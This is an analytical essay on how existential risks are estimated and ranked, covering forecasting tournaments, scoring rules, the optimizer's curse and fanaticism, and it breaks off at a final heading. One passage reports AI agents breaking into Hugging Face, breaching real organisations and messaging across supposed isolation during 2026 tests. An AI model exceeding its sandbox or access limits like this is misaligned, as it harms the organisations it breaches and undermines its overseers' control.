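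Someone who had divided a budget in proportion to the 2008 medians would have spent as much on nanotechnology weapons as on AI. This is a reason to be cautious about whichever threat ranks highest today. But AI was already tied for first in 2008, long before most people took it seriously, so its current ranking isn't only a reaction to recent news.

AI is also unusual in having the same median for a billion deaths as for extinction. Respondents seem to have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone. They thought nuclear war was ten times as likely to kill a billion people as to kill everyone, and natural pandemics a hundred times as likely. AI tied for first because of its estimated chance of causing extinction. Respondents thought five of the other seven threats were at least as likely to kill a billion people.

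Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, although some respondents may have meant a blank as zero. They also suspected that listing the dangers separately had raised the estimates, as support theory predicts. Several respondents wrote in climate change, which was not on the questionnaire. If the listed threats were independent, their medians would combine to about 16%, leaving roughly 3 percentage points of the overall estimate for everything else. This is only a rough check, because the categories overlap and medians from separate questions need not be consistent with each other.

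### The tournament of 2022

Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, looked for better numbers a decade later and found little beyond individual people's estimates and hurried conference surveys. He described the search to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. With Tetlock and others, he set up the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. The experts studied AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general, though only about ten were nuclear specialists.

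The organisers spent about six months writing definitions. "Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant the population falling below 5,000. They asked 59 questions, many of which covered several dates. Some were about the long-run dangers, and others were about nearer events that might be early signs of them.

The tournament had four stages:

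1. Everyone made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions in teams with other superforecasters, experts did so with other experts, and everyone could revise.
3. The organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, who debated and revised again.
4. Each merged team read the forecasts of other teams and made final revisions.

Participants also had to explain their forecasts at every stage, and together wrote more than five million words. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, they could earn most of the prize money by writing persuasive arguments, forecasting nearer events correctly, or guessing what others would forecast, rather than by predicting extinction.

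| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from natural causes other than disease | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2% | 12% |

*Median forecasts. The experts in the AI and nuclear rows are specialists in that threat.*

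People sometimes confuse the overall figures with those for AI. Karger himself did so later in the interview, when he recalled the AI forecasts as 6% and 1%.

Both the experts and the superforecasters considered AI the most likely cause of extinction, but their probabilities differed by a factor of about eight. They disagreed mostly about whether an AI catastrophe would happen at all, and gave similar chances that one would end in extinction. Dividing each group's median probability of extinction by its median probability of catastrophe gives 25% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters.

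The superforecasters ranked the other threats very differently from Ord. Their median for extinction from engineered pathogens was 0.01%, according to a breakdown under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, so they thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely to cause extinction. Ord thought engineered pandemics were about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. His definition is broader, but that would explain the reversal only if it made an enormous difference, and a much larger one for pandemics than for war.

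The superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear war, engineered pathogens and natural causes add up to less than 0.5%, while their total for extinction is 1%. Medians need not add up to the total, but the gap suggests that the superforecasters may have assigned a good deal of probability to other threats.

### Whose numbers to believe

Specialists rated the threat they studied far higher than superforecasters did, about seven times as high for nuclear war and eight times for AI. They may know more about it, or people who already worry about a threat may be more likely to make a career of studying it. The two groups gave almost identical forecasts for natural causes, which is evidence against a possibility Karger had considered, that experts would exaggerate every small probability. Records of asteroids and eruptions give everyone a similar starting point for those forecasts, and the large gaps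 appeared where there were few records.

The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the discussion of the results, one reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, though nobody tested this. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning among the experts he met.

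Estimates also differ between groups of forecasters. Astral Codex Ten found a similar question about global catastrophe on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, where the estimate in the summer of 2022 was 30%. The tournament's superforecasters gave 9%. Both groups include good forecasters, so skill alone doesn't determine the estimate.

Even so, the tournament is much better than the sources it replaced. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy, 2023) treats it as the gold standard for estimating the risk of biological catastrophes, but warns that the forecasts could be wrong.

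### Why so few people changed their minds

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The organisers had hoped that the two groups would learn from each other and move closer together.

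Some participants blamed the format. They wrote comments to anonymous usernames and sometimes waited more than a week for a reply. One had forgotten his own reasoning by the time a reply came. McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions, when the important disagreements were about a few things, such as how suddenly AI might surpass human ability.

The Forecasting Research Institute then held a more intensive debate about AI alone, with 22 people in two groups. The worried group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.1%. The groups barely converged, although they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and Karger thought they understood each other's arguments well by the end.

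The institute also looked for events before 2030 whose outcomes would bring the groups' estimates closer together. The best one it found would close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap, on average. This is partly because sceptics thought the most worrying signs were very unlikely to appear. They gave a 1% chance that an independent evaluator would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They said such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%.

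The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. For a broader set of outcomes over the next 1,000 years, which included AI causing the death of half of humanity, the worried group gave a 40% chance and the sceptics gave 30%. Both groups also thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Much of their dispute is therefore about how soon things could go wrong, which matters a great deal for how urgently to act.

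People's estimates may also reflect how fragile they think the world is in general. In the tournament, those who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear and biological threats. Recruiting a more pessimistic panel will therefore probably raise the estimates in several rows of the table.

### Writing down a very small probability

Karger points out that most research on forecasting concerns events with probabilities between 20% and 80%. The probabilities of existential threats are far below this range, and people have trouble expressing such small numbers even when they have thought about them.

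Rounding is the simplest problem. If a questionnaire accepts only whole percentages, someone who thinks a threat has a 0.1% chance must write either 0%, which treats the threat as impossible, or 1%, which overstates its probability tenfold. Accepting decimals only partly solves this, because people like round numbers. Visual scales can help. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) found that people in a health survey gave fewer answers of 0%, 50% and 100% when they marked a point on a visual scale than when they wrote down a number.

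People may also take a percentage scale as a hint about what a reasonable answer looks like. They hear percentages for things like election results, and odds for things like winning the lottery. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in surveys of college graduates. When it asked for percentages, the median estimate was 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI. It then asked people to complete the phrase "1 in X" after showing them ten examples, including a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn American would become president. The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

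The estimate for extinction from any cause was about 750,000 times lower with the second form. At 1 in 15 million, it is almost certainly too low, since Ord's estimate for asteroids alone is 1 in a million over a century. The examples probably led people to give tiny numbers, just as a percentage scale may lead them to give large ones. The experiment changed the format and added examples at the same time, so it can't separate the two effects. It does show that many people have no settled number in mind, and that a survey of the public could make extinction look either fairly likely or almost impossible, depending on the form of the question.

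An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller in the tournament, because superforecasters are used to probabilities and most experts already had an opinion. This is reasonable, but even a much smaller effect would matter. If asking for odds lowered the AI experts' median by a factor of only 100, it would fall from 3% to 0.03%.

The tournament's individual answers also varied enormously. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts them into annual risks. Over the whole period to 2100, the lowest non-zero answer for extinction from any cause comes to about 1 in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times lower than Ord's figure for asteroids alone. Some people answered exactly zero. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a survey of AI experts in which estimates of the chance of extinction within five years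 ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

When experts' answers differ widely, the method used to combine them can decide whether a threat looks serious. Suppose nine experts put a threat at 0.01% and a tenth puts it at 30%. The median is 0.01% and the mean is about 3%. The median keeps one careless or eccentric expert from skewing the result, but it would still be 0.01% if the tenth expert had discovered something the other nine had missed.

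### What a score can't measure

Tournaments usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. If the true probability is p and the forecaster writes q, the expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can change only (p − q)². Writing 0% for an event with a true probability of 0.1% adds an average of 0.000001 to the score. Writing 50% for an event with a true probability of 60% adds 0.01, or ten thousand times as much. A participant who wants to win should therefore work on the ordinary questions and spend no time on those about rare events.

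Luck makes this worse. Suppose a tournament includes 20 independent events, each with a 1% chance of happening. There is an 82% chance that none happens, in which case a forecaster who said 0% every time will beat one who correctly said 1%.

A logarithmic score is stricter. The penalty is −ln(r), where r is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so it is infinite if an event they called impossible occurs. But writing 0.01% when the true probability is 0.1% adds only about 0.0014 to the average penalty, compared with 0.02 for writing 50% when the true probability is 60%. And no scoring rule can penalise forecasters for failing to predict extinction, because nobody would be left to apply the penalty. If the organisers are alive to pay out, extinction hasn't happened, and a forecaster who gave it a 0% chance gets the best possible score.

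Before the 2022 tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock noted in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting competitions suit existential risk badly, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. One alternative is reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say, so organisers can pay the rewards straight away. Tournament participants who were good at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every catastrophic and extinction risk.

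Forecasters who do well at reciprocal scoring may be better judges in general. But the method measures how well someone knows the prevailing opinion, so it is a poor way to find out whether that opinion has missed something. A person who has found a danger that everyone else overlooks gains nothing by including it in a prediction of what others will forecast.

### The first answers come in

In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts that had come due, 38 out of 172 when it counted them separately. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Here again, scoring makes a rule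 that ignores rare events look good until one occurs.

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. The institute checked their forecasts for three tests of language models and for the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a 9.7% probability and experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad result alone, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

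The experts therefore did better on AI, though the four questions were so closely related that they count as roughly one test. They did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, but it happened only in AI, so their better AI forecasts could come from general optimism about technology as well as from knowledge.

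The institute had hoped to learn whether people who made accurate short-term forecasts held a particular view of the long-term dangers. It found that the correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of risk were all close to zero.

Faster AI progress gives the superforecasters some reason to raise their 0.38% estimate for extinction from AI. In a survey after the tournament, their median rose to 1% when the institute asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level abilities in all areas, would exist by 2070. So by their own reasoning, even if they were certain of AGI by then, their estimate would be a third of the experts' figure. To raise it further, they would also have to change their minds about whether people could control such systems and whether governments would stop the dangerous ones, and results from a maths competition are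 little evidence about either.

A harsher reading is that people who misjudged the technology so badly deserve less trust about its dangers. That seems fair, but it leaves open whether their estimate is too high or too low. The same applies to the AI experts, who were also surprised.

The next forecasts can be scored in 2030. One question is whether Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 survey, will say by then that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the experts' forecast about AI will again have been more accurate, but that wouldn't settle the dispute about extinction, because both groups already expected advanced AI well before 2100. Their median dates were 2046 for experts and 2060 for superforecasters.

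## Ranking the threats, and why one comes out far ahead

Superforecasters and experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, but both groups consider it the most likely cause of human extinction. Ord also ranked it first, giving it three times the probability of the next entry in his table and 100 times that of nuclear war. AI may lead these rankings because it is the greatest danger. But it is also one of the hardest threats to analyse, and such threats tend to rank highest even when they are no worse than the others, because people can't rule them out and make larger mistakes when estimating them.

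### Garfinkel's argument

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel observes in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* (2022) that people who study existential risk worry most about the threats that are hardest to analyse. Ord described AI in his book as the "most speculative case for a major risk".

Garfinkel's explanation starts with someone who has just heard the basic case for a threat. He thinks that for a few threats, this person could reasonably see about a 10% chance that the threat would lead to existential catastrophe by default. If the person could then get a much clearer view of the threat, they would have about a 90% chance of ending up less worried. Threats that people can study properly will therefore mostly fall down the list, while the ones they can't study will stay near 10%.

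Garfinkel's example is overpopulation, which many serious people in the 1960s and 1970s thought might ruin civilisation. He thinks 10% might have been a fair first estimate of the risk after reading *The Population Bomb*, the 1968 book that made the fear famous. Decades of evidence have shown that overpopulation wasn't a major existential risk. He would not start at 10% for every proposed threat, and for the disappearance of honeybees he would start below 1%.

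In the comments he illustrated the argument with slot machines. Some machines always pay and others never do, and a player starts out 90% sure that any one machine never pays. The player can't see the payout after pulling a lever. Of two machines, one has a model number, so the player can call the manufacturer to ask about it, and the other has no markings. Most likely, the player will soon learn that the first machine never pays and will still give the second a 10% chance of paying. The player should then keep pulling the second lever.

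This is rational because the 10% already allows for the probable disappointment. If the player could find out about the unmarked machine, the average of the two possible results would be:

(0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.1

The player expects to be disappointed nine times out of ten, but the tenth case makes up for it, so lowering the 10% in advance would be a mistake. Similarly, Garfinkel thinks people can sensibly concentrate on AI while accepting that better-informed observers will probably conclude later that they worried too much.

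A reader objected that with enough machines, the player should eventually find one that is easy to check and certain to pay, and then forget about the unmarked one. Garfinkel replied that very few threats seem serious enough at first sight to count as machines. He suggested nuclear war, AI, pandemics, nanotechnology, climate change and overpopulation as candidates. If there are five checkable machines and each has a 10% chance of paying, there is a 59% chance that none of them pays (0.9^5), so the unmarked machine would usually be the most promising one left. With fifty, the chance that none pays is about 0.5%.

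Another reader thought 10% was too high a starting point. So many things could prompt the reaction "maybe that could be a huge threat" that the reader expected to dismiss about 99% of them later. Suppose the reader ends up at 1% for each of those and at certainty for the rest. The probability at the start should then be no more than:

(0.99 × 0.01) + (0.01 × 1) ≈ 0.02

The reader accepted that 10% could be reasonable for a threat that still worried many people who had thought hard about it. Someone else replied that small changes to these assumptions would restore Garfinkel's figure. For instance, if one threat in ten turns out to be certain doom, the calculation gives about 11%. Nobody in the discussion counted how many past warnings had proved correct, though that evidence would help most.

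Garfinkel also noticed that people start with very different probabilities of AI causing extinction. Those who ask how the world would look different if AI were not going to kill everyone seem to start near 50% and wait for evidence to lower their estimate, while he starts low and expects others to give him reasons to raise his. One commenter thought 50% might not be unreasonable for a technology more powerful than humans, even with little evidence about how it would lead to extinction. When the evidence is weak, these starting points largely determine the answer. Garfinkel added that his argument doesn't apply to people who find the existing case for AI extinction close to decisive, because they don't think the threat is hard to analyse.

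### What people have learned about AI since

Garfinkel contrasted AI with climate change, where researchers have tested models, records of past temperature changes and precise concepts such as sea level. For AI in 2022, he listed:

- abstract arguments that relied on vague concepts such as "intelligence" and "objectives";
- rough analogies;
- a single precedent, the evolution of human intelligence;
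- guesses about what future developers would want and believe;
- the behaviour of existing systems, such as programs that had learned to play video games, which he expected to be very different from later AI.

The last item has changed most. Researchers can now watch AI agents that write software, use tools and work together for long periods, and some of these agents have taken serious unauthorised actions. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its own models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

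These incidents are good evidence about loss of control because they show that capable agents can exceed the limits their developers set and coordinate while doing so. In 2022, support for that claim came mostly from argument. OpenAI did not work out until a week after the attack ended that its own agents were probably responsible.

They are much weaker evidence about extinction. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, which is very different from trying to seize power. OpenAI moved to contain them once it found out. For a similar failure to end in extinction, the systems would also have to resist every later attempt to stop them and be able to kill people everywhere, and a break-in at one company provides little evidence about either.

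Suppose that before the incidents someone gave a 20% chance to a serious and widespread loss of control, and a 5% chance that such a loss would lead to extinction. The combined risk is 1%. Even if the incidents made them certain that control would be lost, the combined risk would rise only to 5%, unless they also changed the 5% estimate. They might even lower that estimate if they thought such incidents would lead companies to take more care.

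In Garfinkel's analogy, the player has now found some markings on the second machine. If events like these are three times as likely in a world where AI is a major existential risk as in one where it isn't, a starting credence of 10% should rise to 25%. But sandbox escapes would also be fairly common in a world where people always recovered from them, so the ratio could be closer to one.

### The optimizer's curse

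Garfinkel's argument concerns what a careful person should believe when information is scarce. A separate problem arises when people rank estimates that contain errors. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who always chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect that option to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are right on average.

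Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and an analyst estimates each one with an independent error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, and with ten options it will average 1.54. This happens even though the analyst isn't biased towards any option, because the option with the highest error ranks first.

In his *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof. Call the option with the highest estimate the pick, and the option with the highest true value the best. Then:

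estimate(pick) − true(pick) ≥ estimate(pick) − true(best) ≥ estimate(best) − true(best)

The first step holds because no option is truly worth more than the best one, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than the pick. If the estimates are unbiased, the quantity on the right averages zero, so the overestimate of the pick averages zero or more.

The curse weakens when the options' true values differ, because the best one then needs less luck to come first. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) reports that it weakens more slowly than Smith and Winkler first found, because their simulation contained an error. When the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 rather than the 0.22 first reported, even though the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time.

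It also weakens when the errors go in the same direction. A forecaster who is too gloomy about everything will overestimate every threat, but that won't push one threat above another. This matters for existential risk because, in the 2022 tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for other threats too.

Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior, a judgement of how large such values usually are, so that less reliable estimates move further towards it. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, describes the statistician's own paper, published a year after theirs, which overlapped with it a good deal and used the same family of Bayesian methods. The mathematics is not in dispute, but Ben-Haim asks where the prior comes from, and that is much harder to answer for existential risk.

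### titotal's simulation

In June 2026 the blogger titotal applied the curse to lists like Ord's. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (2026) describes a simulation with four steps:

1. The program creates 100 threats and gives each a true probability of causing extinction. The probabilities start at 1 in 10 million and follow a power law, so threats at least ten times as dangerous are a tenth as common.
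2. It multiplies each probability by a random error. About 68% of the estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth, in either direction.
3. It ranks the estimates and compares the highest with that threat's true probability.
4. It repeats this thousands of times.

The median overestimate of the top-ranked threat's probability was a factor of about 60,000, which titotal rounds to 50,000 or more in the conclusion. In one run, the top-ranked threat had an estimated probability of 6.64% and a true probability of 0.00002%. titotal then changed the settings one at a time.

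| Setting | Default | Change | Median overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of threats | 100 | 10 | About 1,000 times |
| Number of threats | 100 | 1,000 | About 1 million times |
| Typical error, in powers of ten | 2 | 1 or 3 | About 100 times smaller or larger |
| Exponent of the power law | 2 | 1.5 | Noticeably smaller |
| Exponent of the power law | 2 | 4 | Little changed |
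| Bias shared by all estimates | None | Every threat underestimated 1,000-fold | Still at least 10 times |

A lower exponent means that the true risks differ more. At 1.5, threats ten times as dangerous are about a third as common, so the worst threat is more likely to stand out because of its true risk. With few threats, small errors, a low exponent and a strong optimistic bias, the curse disappears and the program can underestimate the top threat. The top estimate is a trillion times too high when there are many threats, large errors and a high exponent.

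In another version, closer to Garfinkel's subject, half of the 100 threats were well studied, with a typical error of a factor of 10, and half were speculative, with a typical error of a factor of 100. Both halves had the same spread of true risks. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-studied one but was really a quarter as dangerous. titotal compares this with Ord's estimates, in which AI is 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war. If Ord thought his AI estimate was that much less reliable than his nuclear war estimate, he could correct for the curse and conclude that nuclear war was the greater danger.

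### Objections to the simulation

titotal argues that a threat's coming first in the ranking is itself information, which can justify cutting its estimate by several powers of ten even when nothing else new has been learned about it. Companies bidding in an auction already reason this way. The winner is usually whoever overvalued the prize most, so a careful bidder offers less than its own estimate.

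Discussion among researchers could remove some of the error, but titotal doubts that it would remove enough. If debate reduced a 50,000-fold overestimate by a factor of 100, the estimate would still be 500 times too high. The tournament also produced little agreement, even after months of debate.

Some people estimate the risk from AI alone, without ranking it against other threats. titotal replies that people ask them about AI, rather than supervolcanoes, because others have already ranked it highly. That is a fair point, but the person answering may have independent reasons for their estimate, in which case the curse affects it much less.

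Analysts may also have already corrected for the curse. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, divided its estimate for a deworming programme by about eight because the evidence depended heavily on one trial. titotal found no existential-risk researcher who had made a similar adjustment, though someone who privately lowers a first guess from 20% to 5% is doing something similar.

titotal concedes that nobody can check the model against real extinctions, and suggests testing researchers on a similar task where the answers are known. The weakest part, on titotal's own account, is the power law. Wars, earthquakes and terrorist attacks roughly follow power laws within each category, but the model needs one that holds between categories, so that it can compare asteroids with AI.

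Readers mostly questioned the settings. dan.pandori thought the result came entirely from giving the true risks too narrow a range and the errors too wide a range. Clara Torres Latorre pointed out that adding threats to widen the range of risks also adds chances for a huge error, which makes the curse worse. titotal tried a run with an exponent of 1.5 and smaller errors, typically a factor of about 30. The most dangerous threat was then 10 million times as dangerous as the least dangerous, but the median overestimate over many runs was still more than 100-fold.

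A reader called Jack_S objected that the model leaves out genuinely dangerous threats from the start. With the default settings, there is only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that any of the 100 threats has a true probability of 1% or more. Because the model creates almost no serious threats, those that look serious will almost always be mistakes.

titotal could answer that the starting value of 1 in 10 million doesn't affect the size of the overestimate. If every true risk were 1,000 times higher, the estimates would be too, and the ratio between them would stay the same. But many of those estimates would exceed 100%, and nobody's list looks like that. A list with one entry at 10% and most others far below it could come from small true risks and very large errors, or from larger true risks and moderate errors. The list alone can't tell a reader which.

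titotal took the size of the errors from the spread of answers in expert surveys, where the highest and lowest can differ by 11 powers of ten. Disagreement that wide does mean that some people are badly wrong. It doesn't follow that a careful person who has read the arguments is typically wrong by a factor of 100, and a combined estimate should do better still if the people behind it make different mistakes.

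### Correcting two estimates

A small example helps show where titotal and Garfinkel differ. Suppose a speculative threat has an estimated probability of 10% and a well-studied one has an estimated probability of 0.1%. The first estimate is 100 times the second, as with AI and nuclear war in Ord's table.

It's easiest to work in powers of ten, so the estimates are −1 and −3. Suppose the true risks of threats like these follow a bell curve on this scale, centred on −5 (1 in 100,000) with a standard deviation of 1. The speculative estimate has an error of 2 and the well-studied one an error of 1. If x is the estimate and σ its error, Bayes' rule gives a corrected curve with this centre and variance:

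centre = (−5 + x/σ²) / (1 + 1/σ²)

variance = 1 / (1 + 1/σ²)

For the speculative threat, the centre is (−5 − 0.25) / 1.25 = −4.2. For the well-studied one it is (−5 − 3) / 2 = −4. The centre gives the median, the value that the true risk is equally likely to be above or below. To get the mean in ordinary probabilities, the calculation has to allow for the long upper tail:

mean = 10^centre × e^(variance × (ln 10)² / 2)

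| | Speculative threat | Well-studied threat |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 1,000 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 |
| Weight the correction gives to the estimate | 20% | 50% |
| Corrected median | 0.6 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Corrected mean | about 5 in 10,000 | about 4 in 10,000 |

The well-studied threat now has the higher median risk, but the speculative threat still has a slightly higher mean. The correction leaves more uncertainty about the speculative threat, including a small chance that it is very dangerous. About half of its mean risk comes from the 2% of cases in which the true risk is higher than roughly 1 in 230.

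titotal reports medians, and they support the conclusion that the top threat is probably far less dangerous than it looks. Garfinkel's argument is about means. His player thinks the unmarked slot machine is probably worthless, so its median payout is zero, but its average payout is still the best available. The two positions are compatible, since a threat can be both probably overrated and the one most worth worrying about.

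Anyone who decides by expected value has to use the mean. Suppose a threat has a 1 in 20 chance of carrying a 1% probability of killing everyone, and is otherwise harmless. The median risk is zero, so a planner who used medians would spend nothing on it. The mean risk is 0.05%, or 4 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion.

But even the mean is far below the original estimate. In the example, the speculative estimate falls 190-fold, from 10% to 0.05%. The gap between mean and median is wider in titotal's main simulation. With its default settings, Bayes' rule gives a threat estimated at 1% a median true risk of about 1 in 3 million and a mean of about 1 in 85,000.

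The order is also fragile. If the speculative estimate had been 1% instead of 10%, its corrected mean would be about 3 in 10,000 and the well-studied threat would lead by either measure. The same would happen if the speculative estimate's error were 3 instead of 2. MaxReith, another of titotal's readers, had made the general point that when all the estimates are equally unreliable, the correction shrinks them without changing their order, so the threat with the highest estimate is still the best choice. When some are less reliable than others, the best choice may be a well-studied threat with a lower estimate.

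The prior matters more than anything else in the calculation. If the bell curve were centred on 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the corrected means would be a little under 2% for the speculative threat and about 0.4% for the well-studied one. Jim Buhler asked titotal what could justify a prior here. An analyst who compares health charities knows from experience that few are extraordinarily effective, but has no such experience comparing causes as different as health and extinction. Daniel Friedrich added that for AI he couldn't tell whether a prior should raise or lower his estimate. It might suggest that doom is unlikely, but assuming that AI progress will stall also takes a lot of confidence.

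### Why so many people share the ranking

If rankings were mostly noise, different people should put different threats first. In titotal's simulation, the top threat changes almost every time. But in actual rankings, AI, nuclear war and pandemics keep appearing near the top. According to titotal, this is because the people who made the rankings influenced each other.

The size of the correction depends on how far that is true. Suppose ten people estimate the speculative threat, each with an error of 2, and their estimates average 10%. If their mistakes are independent, the average has an error of only about 0.6, and the corrected mean is 1.5%. If they mostly share the same mistakes, with a correlation of 0.8, the average has an error of 1.8, only slightly less than one person's, and the corrected mean is 0.07%.

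titotal's account begins with the movement's founders. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, named a war fought with nanotechnology as the top threat in 1999 and expected it by 2015. In the early 2000s he decided that AI was worse. He founded a research institute and the rationalist movement, which mixed closely with effective altruism from its early days, and he wrote a chapter on AI for a book that Nick Bostrom co-edited. Ord later worked alongside Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which titotal's post confuses with the Future of Life Institute. titotal thinks that if different people had been influential, effective altruists might now be debating the chance of an alien invasion.

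The dates and connections are well documented, so ideas could have spread this way, but they don't show that people accepted the ideas because of who held them. Jack_S replied that many people had come to the same worry independently, and named the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as Chinese academics. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control, decades before any of these organisations existed. It is hard to say how independently recent converts reached their view, since most had probably heard the earlier arguments.

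Deference, where people adopt the view of someone they trust, would produce the same pattern. The best evidence suggests that people don't defer much, since participants in the tournament rarely adopted each other's views. But most of them already had an opinion or a record as forecasters. A student who reads *The Precipice* as an introduction to the subject may be much more willing to accept its numbers.

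Self-selection has somewhat more support. People who think AI will probably kill everyone have a strong reason to work on it and recruit others, while titotal suggests that those who think the danger is small may leave out of annoyance. The tournament is consistent with this explanation. Many of its experts had links to effective altruism, and specialists gave high estimates for threats in their own fields, though their expertise could also explain those estimates.

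Selection can affect arguments as well as people. In *Skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere says he distrusts very high estimates of the risk partly because of how people find and spread arguments. If far more people look for ways AI could cause doom than for reasons it might not, the published case will look lopsided whatever the truth is. Sempere presents this as his opinion.

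Few of the superforecasters had chosen a career in existential risk, but they still put AI first among the named threats, so self-selection can't be the whole reason for its rank. However, they rated extinction from AI only about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. The specialists' estimates were much higher, with nearly the same ratio. Ord's estimate for AI was 100 times his estimate for nuclear war, although he also counted outcomes other than extinction.

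Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one hears, could also keep a ranking in place. A reader who has seen Ord's 1 in 10 may think of 5% as cautious and 0.01% as eccentric. In the surveys of college graduates, answers depended heavily on the question's format and examples, which suggests that people with no settled view are easily swayed. But those surveys didn't directly test anchoring among researchers. Someone could do that by asking newcomers to the field for their estimates before and after they saw a published table, and comparing any change with that in a group that never saw one.

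## How small a probability may be ignored

Expected value can favour spending money on a danger that is probably not real. A one in a million chance of saving 8 billion people is worth 8,000 lives in expectation, and few people would object to paying for that. This reasoning becomes a problem when the stakes can grow without limit, because large enough stakes can then make up for any probability above zero, however small.

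*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) describes a donor choosing which of two charities to give $2,000. One would spend it on bednets and certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other would research how to compute with positronium, a form of matter that should be common in the far future. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that such computers might run forever if the universe had the right structure, which it probably doesn't. If they did, they could support infinitely many blissful simulated lives. Even if the donation had only a 1 in 10^100 chance of making this happen, the research would have the higher expected value.

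Pascal's mugging, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2009, has a similar structure. An unarmed stranger asks for a man's wallet and promises to come back with an enormous reward. Suppose the man values his wallet at one happy day and gives the promise a one in a trillion chance of being true. Handing over the wallet then has a positive expected value if the stranger promises more than a trillion happy days, and if the man names a lower probability, the stranger can name a bigger reward. One response is that bigger promises are harder to believe. If a promise ten times as large is a hundred times less likely to be true, raising it lowers the expected value of the offer. But the man would need a reason to think that his probability should always fall faster than the reward grows.

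Philosophers call the general view fanaticism. Wilkinson defines it as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, some finite value V is so large that a chance ε of V is better than v for certain. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, applies the idea to disasters as well, so that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of a far more extreme disaster is even worse.

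### Fifty thousand trades

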